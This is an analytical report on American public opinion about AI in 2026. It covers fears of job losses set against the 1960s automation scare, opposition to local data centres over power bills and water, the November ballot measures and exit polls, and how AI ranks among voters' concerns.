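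None of these polls can separate reasonable judgment from wishful thinking. To do that, a pollster could ask workers what percentage of jobs like theirs will disappear within ten years, and then how likely their own job is to disappear in that time. If the average answer to the second question were much lower, workers as a group would be too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about everyone else.

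### The labor market in 2026

The evidence on employment is mixed. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reported in October that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a month, which had rarely happened since the 1960s. But hiring was weak, and Americans estimated that they had a 46% chance of finding another job within three months if they lost theirs, near the record low.

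Low layoffs are good evidence that AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work. They are weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave. That would hurt people looking for their first job but affect almost no one else. Weak hiring can have many other causes, though, and studies published in 2026 disagree about whether AI has reduced the hiring of young people. McClain and Park note that many economists have warned that AI threatens jobs, while others argue that it creates them.

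Public worry about finding work also began to rise before the latest jump in fear of AI. Brown and Rothschild chart a Pew question on how concerned people are that those who want to work can't find jobs. The share answering "very concerned" rose from 27% in July 2022 to 48% in early October 2026, when Pew surveyed 5,062 adults. The largest single increase, from 31% to 40%, came between January and September 2024. AI may have contributed, but slow hiring would worry people anyway.

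Berkowitz cites an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. This is a poor guide to the number of jobs lost, because dozens of friends and classmates may know about the same layoff, and workers may not know the real reason they were let go. But the survey does show how a fairly small number of losses could make the threat feel close.

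### The automation scare of the 1960s

The 1960s fear began with high unemployment. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), an economics blog post, recounts that unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, after a ten-month recession. In February 1961, *Time* ran an article called "The Automation Jobless". It reported that 5.4 million people were unemployed and that many labor experts blamed automation for much of this, but it acknowledged that nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the recession.

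*Time*'s worry would be familiar today. Service and office jobs had made up for many lost factory jobs, but automation was starting to eliminate office jobs too. New industries had once hired far more people than the old ones let go, and the magazine feared that the latest ones would not do the same, particularly for workers with few skills.

President Kennedy raised the subject that May, in the speech that proposed sending a man to the Moon. He asked Congress for a four-year program to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers, particularly in places where technology had contributed to chronic unemployment.

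Economists and union leaders argued over the cause of unemployment. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), "expansionists" thought people were out of work because demand for goods and services was too weak, while "structuralists" mainly blamed automation. The cause determined whether a tax cut was the right remedy. It would bring the jobs back if demand was too weak, but would mostly help people who already had work if employers no longer needed the skills of the unemployed. Walter Reuther, the leader of the autoworkers' union, began between the two camps and moved toward the structuralists as factory jobs kept disappearing.

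Commentary's *Automation and the State*, an essay from the period, made the structuralist case. It said that national output had recently grown by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The car, steel and clothing industries were mature and could meet normal growth in sales with fewer workers, so they were unlikely to rehire the people they had let go.

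The most radical version came in March 1964, when a group of more than 30 academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Most of it was about "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights. The group argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labor. Since most people got their income from jobs, they would lose the means to buy goods just as goods became abundant. The group therefore asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

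Few politicians went that far, but many took the problem seriously. Senators of both parties introduced proposals for a national inquiry. When a U.S. Senate (1964) subcommittee met to consider them, its chairman said it had already heard from about 26 witnesses on the subject. Johnson signed the law creating a commission on automation that August. By then, unemployment had fallen to 5.0%.

It is harder to say how worried the public was. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" among both the press and the American public in the mid-1960s. But magazine articles and Senate hearings mostly record what journalists and politicians thought, and they give no percentage to compare with Quinnipiac's 70%. The commission's chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, thought that the vast majority of people had accepted technological change as beneficial, even though fear of unemployment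 had led some to question it. The public could have both feared automation and accepted it as beneficial, just as many Americans now expect AI to bring growth and eliminate jobs.

### Why the alarm ended

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had 14 members, including Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. Thomas Watson of IBM also served, but he dissociated himself from any recommendations on computers because his company sold them. *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission's final report, published in February 1966, argued that total demand mostly determined how many people were out of work and for how long, while technology helped to determine who lost their jobs and where. The report's best-known phrase is "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

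According to Bowen's introduction, output per hour of work had grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so each year the country needed about 3% less labor to produce the same amount. The labor force was about to grow by 1.9% a year. If working hours stayed the same, output had to grow by 1.03 × 1.019 − 1, or almost 5% a year, to keep unemployment from rising. When spending grew more slowly than that, unemployment went up, even without dramatic changes in any factory.

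The structuralists were therefore partly right about the mechanism. Productivity had grown by only 2% a year in the 35 years before 1947, so technology and other improvements had since raised the annual growth needed for full employment by about one percentage point. They were wrong to think that demand could not grow fast enough to compensate.

The economy did grow fast enough. Unemployment had already fallen from 7.1% to 5.4% by early 1964, as the country recovered from the recession. Large tax cuts followed, and it fell to 3.8% by February 1966, so about half of the improvement came before the tax cuts. The commission credited five years of expansionary policy, but the effect of that policy is hard to separate from the ordinary recovery. The war in Vietnam probably helped toward the end. But unemployment was down to 5.0% in August 1964, before the United States sent large combat forces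 there, so the war can't explain most of the fall. Retraining can't either, since Kennedy's program was for several hundred thousand people over four years and millions were out of work.

The pessimists also expected the machines too soon. The American Interest describes the Unimate, an industrial robot that debuted in 1961, picking red-hot door handles off a General Motors production line in New Jersey. People who had seen one working could reasonably have expected thousands more within a few years, but early industrial robots failed to catch on.

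### The workers and places that lost

Full employment did not help everyone. Bowen's introduction lists the damage done by technological change, some of it before the scare. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and Bowen called Appalachia, the mountainous region that produced much of the coal, "evidence of our failure to cope". Mechanical cotton pickers and combine harvesters pushed Black farm workers off the land. Many moved to the cities, where slow growth had made jobs scarce and machines were reducing the number of less-skilled factory jobs they could qualify for. Even after the recovery, the country had 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War in 1953. When a plant closed in a town with one industry, the whole town's economy could fail.

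All of this can be true when the national unemployment rate is 3.8%. A new job in California doesn't help a miner in West Virginia unless the miner can move there, do the work and get hired.

The commission rejected the idea of mass technological unemployment, but it took these losses seriously enough to recommend measures that went well beyond retraining. It wanted the government to employ people who could not find other work and to guarantee every family a minimum income. It also recommended 14 years of free public education and permanent help for families who moved away from declining areas. Congress enacted neither the job guarantee nor the general income floor.

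### How far the 1960s are a guide to AI

Many Americans seem to accept the comparison between AI and earlier automation without finding it comforting. The simplest argument from this history, that people were wrong about automation then and are therefore wrong about AI now, may not reassure them. In YouGov's poll of late May, 54% agreed with a statement adapted from Sam Altman, that AI's effect on jobs will resemble the effects of earlier technologies. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. If opinion did not change between the polls, at least 24% of Americans must hold both views, because the two shares add up to 124%. They may be thinking of earlier job losses, such as those among miners.

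A more serious problem with the argument is that the two fears are about different things. In 1961 people were trying to explain existing unemployment and blamed machines too much, and the recovery showed that their explanation was wrong. In 2026 layoffs are very low, and most of the fear is about the next 10 or 20 years. There is little unemployment for a recovery to reduce, so a good year for the economy can't refute the fear the way 1965 did.

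For the 1960s outcome to repeat, spending would have to keep up with AI's productivity gains. If AI raised output per hour by 10% a year, demand would need to grow by more than 10% a year to keep a growing labor force working the same hours. No large rich economy has sustained growth close to that rate. People could also work less, as they have in the past, through shorter weeks, longer vacations and earlier retirement. That would be a good outcome only if their incomes held up.

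There would also have to be enough work left that people do better or more cheaply than machines. An article in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 criticized the commission for assuming this, using horses as an example. The number of horses in the United States rose until about 1910, and their food and working hours had been improving. A commission on horse employment in 1907 could have projected those trends forward and recommended tax cuts to keep every horse busy. Cars and tractors then took over most of their work, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs. The reviewer noted that the economist David Ricardo had reached a similar conclusion about people in 1821. Ricardo at first believed that workers would share in the benefits of machinery through cheaper goods, but later decided that machines could cause a lasting drop in the demand for labor.

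Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, so a person who loses a job in a factory can work in a hospital. This is largely what happened after the 1960s, and it worked because a machine built to handle door handles couldn't also care for patients. Those who think AI is different say this has changed, since software that can learn many kinds of work may be able to learn the new jobs too, perhaps faster than people can. HRreview's *Public fears AI job losses as entry-level roles come under pressure* reports a British survey in which half of respondents thought that, for this reason, job losses from AI could be worse than those in a normal recession. Most also agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

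People in 1961 also had reasons to think their machines were different, and the reasons *Time* gave sound much like today's. Conversable Economist is wary of claims that this time is different because they often seem plausible when made and less so a decade later, though it accepts that nobody can prove the future will be like the past. That is a fair reason for doubt, and the Unimate is a good warning about forecasts with short deadlines. Both are reasons to expect people to exaggerate how soon machines will take over, but they don't show that machines never could. The most useful evidence would come from new occupations. The 1960s pattern is holding if companies hire people for the new kinds of work they create, and has broken if they give that work to AI from the start.

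The answer would affect what the government should do. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect Americans from job losses caused by AI, 54% wanted it to make sure there were new jobs for those who lost theirs, and 17% wanted it to give people money directly. Creating jobs is close to what the commission recommended in 1966, and it makes sense if people are still worth hiring. If AI could do the new jobs more cheaply too, the government would have to pay employers to hire people or hire them itself, and a guaranteed income of the kind proposed in *The Triple Revolution* would look much less radical. The New York Review's critic had made a related point, that horses replaced by tractors would have continued to prosper if they had owned stocks or real estate.

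## Data centres, water and electricity in the 2026 elections

Job losses from AI are still mostly a forecast, but companies are already building data centres, the large buildings that house the servers AI runs on. These became a political issue in 2026. In February and March, 49% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they opposed new data centres in their area. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61%, strong opposition had risen from 31% to 44%, and support had fallen from 21% to 14%.

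Expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over the same months. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% in the spring to 68%, a difference within the margin of error. Among the people Annenberg interviewed both times, opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points, so a change in who answered can't explain the increase. By August protesters were rallying against data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

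People who used AI heavily were nearly as likely to oppose a local data centre (60%) as people who never used it (64%). Only 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, so at least three in ten opposed having one without expecting that. Opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, though it grew at least as fast among people aged 65 and over, from 41% to 57%. Opposition rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

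Many of these opinions were probably new. A June CBS News poll, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), found that few Americans said they knew a lot about data centres. Annenberg also found that the same people's spring and summer answers had a correlation of 0.55 on data centres and 0.64 on AI's effect on the country, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### How many are opposed

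Early in 2026, support for local data centres varied widely between polls. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a *Politico* poll, reported in February, in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed one. In March, Quinnipiac University found 24% in favour and 65% opposed.

Quinnipiac asked about an "AI data center", while Annenberg's question didn't mention AI and let people say they neither supported nor opposed new data centres, as 30% did in the spring. If slightly more than half of that group had said "oppose" when given only two choices, Annenberg's 49% would have matched Quinnipiac's 65%. *Politico*'s result is harder to reconcile, though its respondents may have answered before they had heard about the controversy. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long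 and Blaeser, 2026) reports that by July, attitudes in a new *Politico* poll were more negative and more divided by party than six months earlier.

Most polls since May have found majority opposition to local data centres. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which seven in ten adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% of all adults who were strongly opposed. At the end of August, YouGov reported a similar result in *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). An October CNBC poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found 63% against a nearby AI data centre and 13% in favour.

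Fewer people object to data centres in general than to one in their own town. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least a quarter of these voters therefore objected to data centres locally but not nationally, a pattern familiar from local opposition to nuclear reactors. In a national YouGov poll, 51% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good for it.

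### The reasons people give

In March, Quinnipiac read opponents three possible reasons for their opposition and asked which applied. Electricity costs came first (72%), followed by water use (64%) and noise (41%). Because only opponents heard the list, the 72% amounts to about 47% of all adults. The list left out any objection to AI itself or to the companies that build it, so the question didn't measure how common those objections are.

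Fewer people raise any one of these subjects unprompted. In August, a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults found 65% opposed to data centres in their communities and asked respondents for their reasons in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned harm to the environment, including draining the local water supply, and 15% mentioned their quality of life. As with Gallup's list of Y2K precautions, some people who chose water from Quinnipiac's list probably would not have thought of it themselves.

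Many Americans were already worried about AI's environmental impact before 2026. In a 2025 poll for EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 72% were at least somewhat concerned and 41% at least very concerned. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 13 points, smaller than for any other industry in the poll. The concern had grown by September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

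Electricity bills seem to matter most. The polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters for OpenAI in late October. Lundry reports that higher bills were their most common worry about data centres, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid (15% each) and water use (13%). In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. Americans had been less sure in the spring, when Annenberg asked how AI would affect household utility costs over the next ten years. In that survey, 38% expected a negative effect, 14% expected a positive one, and 26% didn't know.

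In *Politico*'s early poll, support for a local data centre fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support by 14 points, and the next $45 by only 11 more. If people were just weighing the money against the benefits, $5 should have mattered much less than $50. Many of those who changed their answer at $5 probably objected to paying anything for a technology company's building. Respondents were also told that their bill would rise, although whether data centres raise bills is disputed.

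### Water and power as measured

Data centres use a much larger share of US electricity than of US water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report to Congress estimated that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018, and projected a share of between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. It also estimated that they directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is a little over two cups a day for each American, compared with the 80 or so gallons a day that the average American uses at home. Power plants consumed roughly twelve times as much water generating the data centres' electricity, which brings the total to nearly two gallons a day for each American.

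Despite these averages, a large data centre can use much of a small town's water. The Dalles is a dry city in Oregon with about 16,000 people and several Google data centres. The city went to court to keep Google's water use secret from *The Oregonian*, then gave up and released the records, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Fears for the local supply are more likely to be right in a place like that than in a city with a big river. A data centre can also be designed to use much less water if its owner accepts a higher electricity bill for cooling.

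Electricity works differently because a grid spreads costs over millions of customers. New demand can raise everyone's bills when utilities build plants and power lines to meet it and charge all their customers for them. It can also raise the price of generating capacity when supply is short. But new demand can lower bills by spreading the cost of existing lines over more sales. Lawrence Berkeley researchers reported in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less from 2019 to 2024 in states where demand grew faster.

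That is less true where power is scarce. PJM runs the grid in Ohio, Virginia and all or part of 11 other states. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough capacity for the year from June 2025 to data centres, including some not yet built. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In 2024 its legislature's auditors concluded that the data centres were paying their own costs under the rates then in force, but that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Both figures fall between the two prices in *Politico*'s test.

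The fear about bills is reasonable in much of the country, and the fear about water is reasonable in some places. But fuel prices and the replacement of old power lines have also raised bills. Lundry cites a Consumer Reports finding that about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electricity bill had risen, and many of them live far from any large data centre. A town that keeps a data centre out may not save its residents money, because one built two counties away on the same grid would have much the same effect on their bills. Keeping it out would still spare them the noise, the loss of land and usually the demand for water.

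### The vote on 3 November

On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article for the election site Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments, including data centres.

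Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. The state already has more than 200 operating data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new ones. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents forced a vote after the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Voters overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

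Lundry, who built a tracker for the measures, counts 47 of them, and the side favouring restrictions on data centres won 46. Much of the difference from Ballotpedia's count seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia three. Voters cast about 260,000 votes across the 47 measures, and 73% went to the side favouring restrictions. That is lopsided, but less so than winning 40 out of 41 measures, because a side with about three-quarters of the vote nearly everywhere wins almost every local measure.

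These towns were also not a random sample of the country. A town was more likely to hold a vote if someone had proposed a data centre there or if enough residents were angry enough to collect signatures. The ballot count alone would therefore be weak evidence of what Americans in general think.

The wording on the ballot also seems to have mattered. The restricting side averaged 76% on the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% on the nine that didn't. It averaged 79% on votes about a specific project but 51% on general rules, such as adopting zoning or requiring a citywide vote on any big development. Lundry concludes that voters reject a data centre they can picture. General rules also restrict other kinds of building, so some people may have voted against them for reasons unrelated to data centres. The Harwood result, which pulls the average down, came from only 430 voters.

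Exit polls showed opposition well beyond these towns. NBC News and CBS News each found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. In the CBS results, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. The two networks have shared one exit poll in past elections, so the matching figures are probably not independent. But the Associated Press ran its own survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), and Lundry reports that about three-quarters were opposed.

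### How AI could drive 1% of votes

A week after the election, the pollster Brent Buchanan suggested that AI had mattered little to voters. When his Republican firm, Cygnal, asked people what drove their vote, AI was "the bottom option at one percent", according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Yet in the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

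The table sets out the main results by the kind of question behind them.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll, 3 November | Opinion of a data centre in the voter's community | 76% opposed |
| NBC exit poll, 3 November | How big a factor AI and data centres were in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor AI data centres were in the vote | About 25% crucial |
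| TrueDot, October, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, October, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all, then how much | 33% said they did |
| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centres |
| NBC poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
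| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

A voter might be angry about grocery prices, somewhat less angry about corruption, and opposed to a data centre planned outside town. This voter could vote to ban the data centre, tell NBC that data centres were a major factor, and still name the cost of living when asked what drove their vote. All three answers would be honest. Cygnal's 1% excludes this voter and everyone else for whom AI came second or third.

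The exit poll let voters rate any number of issues as factors. Corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. AI and data centres came well behind, at 56%. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues. When voters can choose only one answer, the shares have to add up to 100%, and an issue that ranks fifth gets almost nothing. Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem has the same effect on lesser worries.

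TrueDot's experiment shows how much the "factor" questions exaggerate the influence of data centres on votes. The firm split its sample at random and asked half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote; 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said they had. Asking "how much" implies that there was some influence, and many people go along with it. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but the 24-point gap comes from comparing two random halves of the same sample, which is hard to rig. NBC's question was closer to the first version, so its 56% probably overstates the influence.

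The 1% figure also needs careful reading, because Buchanan referred to "AI", and someone who voted against a candidate over a data centre might have called that a matter of electricity prices or local development. But the figure was only 3% in the two polls that named data centres, so different wording would not have made AI a leading issue.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *It Was a Data Center Election After All* that data centres helped to defeat Republicans, because anger about them fed anger about prices and Donald Trump was almost alone in praising them. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted,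 "the face of data centers". Even a few voters can matter in a race like that, since each 1% of the electorate that switches from one party to the other changes the margin by two points.

But Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. That comparison proves little, because candidates choose their themes to suit their race. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. That would have happened even if nobody had voted on the issue, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. Most Republicans also opposed them but still voted mainly for Republicans.

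Data centres could not have decided much in some races, because both parties had moved in the same direction on them. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, had both grown more sceptical of data centres before the election. A voter who cares a lot about data centres has no reason to switch parties if both candidates oppose them. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. That fits the polls better than Reason's account, though it doesn't rule out an effect in close races.

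### Whether people are really voting against AI

Annenberg's surveys are good evidence that opposition to data centres is not just opposition to AI. Opposition to data centres rose 12 points between spring and summer, but views of AI did not become more negative, and heavy AI users were no less opposed to data centres than everyone else. The CNBC poll found a similar split among Trump's most committed supporters, who identify with the MAGA movement. About 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Yet only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, while 40% would oppose one.

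People also dislike data centres when the question doesn't mention AI. In YouGov's *National Pre-election Study* (2026), 52% of 3,915 likely voters thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26% thought they were good. The survey, conducted on 27–30 October, described them only as large buildings housing servers for "storing and transmitting data". This is weaker evidence than it looks, since by late October most voters had presumably heard that the new data centres were for AI.

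Some of the anger was at politicians rather than about AI or electricity. When TrueDot asked what had affected people's vote, 28% said that politicians weren't listening, while 23% named the data centres. Voters in Wilmington and in Ashville, Ohio, overruled their local governments.

There is also evidence that concern about AI contributes to the opposition to data centres. In TrueDot's poll, 15% of voters said AI's harms were what worried them about data centres, as many as chose strain on the grid. Adults under 30 are the most opposed to data centres and also the most negative about AI. The timing fits too, since Ohio had scores of data centres before 2026 without a wave of bans, and Reason calls the subject "a practical non-issue as early as last year". The new data centres are often much larger than the old ones, which could explain some of the change, but people had also learned to connect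 them with AI.

Participants in Buchanan's focus groups raised objections that cheaper electricity would not address. They called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some apparently wondered whether the centres would be used to collect more personal information. Telling them that data centres also run GPS and Netflix didn't help much. Some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more centres should be built. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event, thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but he warned against dismissing their complaints about bills and water as irrational.

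Lundry notes that people can vote against a data centre but not against grocery prices. They couldn't vote directly against AI either, because no town had a ballot measure on whether companies should build more powerful models. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI could vote against a data centre because it was the only part of AI on the ballot. None of these polls included a question about another large user of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so it is hard to tell how much of the opposition any such project would face.

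AI itself is probably not most opponents' main objection, though it may make them less willing to tolerate the other drawbacks of data centres. Technology companies could test this by paying for their own power supply and guaranteeing that local bills won't rise. *Politico*'s price test suggests this would help, because respondents were far more willing to accept a data centre that cost them nothing. But even with no price attached, only 37% supported one, and opinion has hardened since.

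## How the worries rank against one another and against other problems

Data centres gave Americans something about AI to vote on, yet Cygnal found that AI drove only 1% of votes. Gallup gets a similar figure from an open-ended question. Each month it phones a random sample of adults (1,200 in July 2026, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026)) and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

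### AI among the country's problems

In Gallup's running table, *Most Important Problem*, 1% of respondents named "advancement of computers/technology" in August and September 2026, up from less than 0.5% from May to July. In a sample of 1,200, 1% is about 12 people and less than 0.5% is fewer than six, so the August increase could come from a handful of respondents. The category also never exceeded 1% in an earlier set of results that goes back to November 2025 (Gallup, 2026).

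Gallup's technology category covers more than AI, presumably including complaints about smartphones, and it could also miss some worries about AI. Gallup might count "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, for example, or an objection to a data centre under energy or the environment. But those three categories and technology added up to only about 3% in September. Unless many of the people who named the cost of living were thinking of data centres, very few Americans had AI in mind.

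Most problems get few mentions on this question, where respondents give about 1.3 answers each. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. Crime, education, terrorism and the environment got 1% each, the same as technology. People can care about a problem without naming it here. Only 3% named health care, but *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50% of registered voters called it extremely important before the midterms, the same share as for the economy.

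AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 to name, in their own words, up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. Of these adults, 41% mentioned health care. AI didn't make the top ten, where taxes came last at 13%. Having room for fewer answers can explain why so few people mention health care to Gallup, but it can't fully explain why so few mention AI. The survey came before the 2026 fights over data centres, but Gallup's technology category stood at 1% in both December 2025 and September 2026.

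Far more people call AI an important issue when the pollster names it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. Naming issues also raises the figures for the others, and AI was still well behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war in Iran (64%).

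In Gallup's October poll of registered voters, 30% called the construction of data centres extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 47% said the same of the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of that list. The 30% for data centres is not comparable with the 35% for AI, because "extremely important" is a strong answer. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew the economy was "very important" to their vote, while 50% called it extremely important in Khatib's article.

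The Argument's poll of registered voters, described by Jain, falls between the open questions and the long lists. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Senior congressional staff seem to have judged this about right. In an April survey of them, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

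### Which harm comes first

Privacy ranks worst in both polls here that asked about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center gives each area a net score, the percentage expecting AI to have a positive impact minus the percentage expecting a negative one. Personal privacy and data security scored lowest of the 13 areas, at −63. Children's safety online scored −50, and employment and jobs scored −46. Only medical research had a positive score, at +41.

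*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll with a shorter list. Voters said by 63% to 13% that AI hurts privacy, a net score of −50, and by 56% to 21% that it hurts job creation, a net score of −35. Fox didn't ask about children's safety. If that item is left out of the other poll, both polls have the same two harms at the top.

The order was different in AP-NORC's September poll because it asked what the government should prioritise in its approach to AI. Human control and protecting workers ranked highest, each rated highly important by about eight in ten adults, and most adults also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers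 on human control, workers and innovation but differed on the environment and on competition with other countries.

The table lists the questions behind these rankings. The first four rows compare AI with other public problems, and the last three compare AI's effects, or the government's aims for AI, with one another.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, September 2026 | Adults | Most important problem facing the country today (open) | Government 30%, cost of living 13%, economy 11%, immigration 10%; technology 1% |
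| AP-NORC, December 2025 | 1,146 adults | Up to five problems the government should work on in 2026 (open) | Immigration 44%, economy in general 22%, health care reform 21%; AI not in the top ten |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Top two issues | AI 6% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | 1,119 adults | Issues among the most important in the respondent's vote (closed) | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64%, AI 35% |
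| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | Whether AI's impact on each area will be positive or negative | Privacy −63, children's safety −50, jobs −46, news accuracy −39, competition with China −38, education −11, government services −7, medical research +41 |
| Fox News, April 2026, in Balara | 1,001 registered voters | Whether AI helps, hurts or makes no difference to each area | Privacy −50, job creation −35, national economy −15, people's daily lives −5, own personal life −4, US competitiveness +6 |
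| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Fortune | 2,140 adults | How important each aim should be in the government's approach to AI | Human control and workers about 80%; environment and economy, most; innovation about half; competing with China slightly fewer |

Privacy topped two of the three rankings but was not among the aims AP-NORC reported in the third. Fox's six areas did not include human control. A headline saying that Americans worry most about privacy, or about losing control of AI, may therefore depend on what the pollster included.

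Small differences between survey questions also matter. Annenberg's respondents were heavily negative about AI's impact on "U.S. competition with China", but Fox's were slightly positive about its effect on US competitiveness with other countries, a gap of 44 points. Someone who thinks AI is making the rivalry with China more dangerous could call its impact negative and still believe it helps the United States compete.

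Annenberg concludes that the areas closest to people's own lives get the worst ratings. Privacy, children and jobs fit that description, but competition with China, which is remote from most people's lives, scored −38, and education, which is close to most families' lives, scored only −11. The Fox poll results also fit this conclusion poorly, because voters were far less negative about AI's effect on their own lives, where 30% said it hurts and 26% said it helps, than about its effect on job creation in the country. People seem to be most negative about particular things they could lose, whether or not they have felt any loss themselves.

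A net score also measures how many people expect harm, not how bad they think it will be. If nearly everyone expected to lose a little privacy and only half expected to lose a job, privacy would score worse even if people minded losing a job far more. AP-NORC's question comes closer to measuring importance, but respondents could call every aim very important. None of these polls made people give up one protection to get another.

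Jobs are the safest choice for the top worry across the different lists. They came third among Annenberg's 13 areas and second among Fox's six, and protecting workers roughly tied for first among the government's aims. Privacy may well belong above jobs, but AP-NORC's results aren't enough to confirm it.

It is harder to rank catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI kills very large numbers of people or ends human control of the future. The AP-NORC result on human control is the nearest comparison with an everyday harm. It suggests a tie with jobs but is weak evidence of fear. The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival answered a separate question, so that figure can't be compared with Annenberg's scores.

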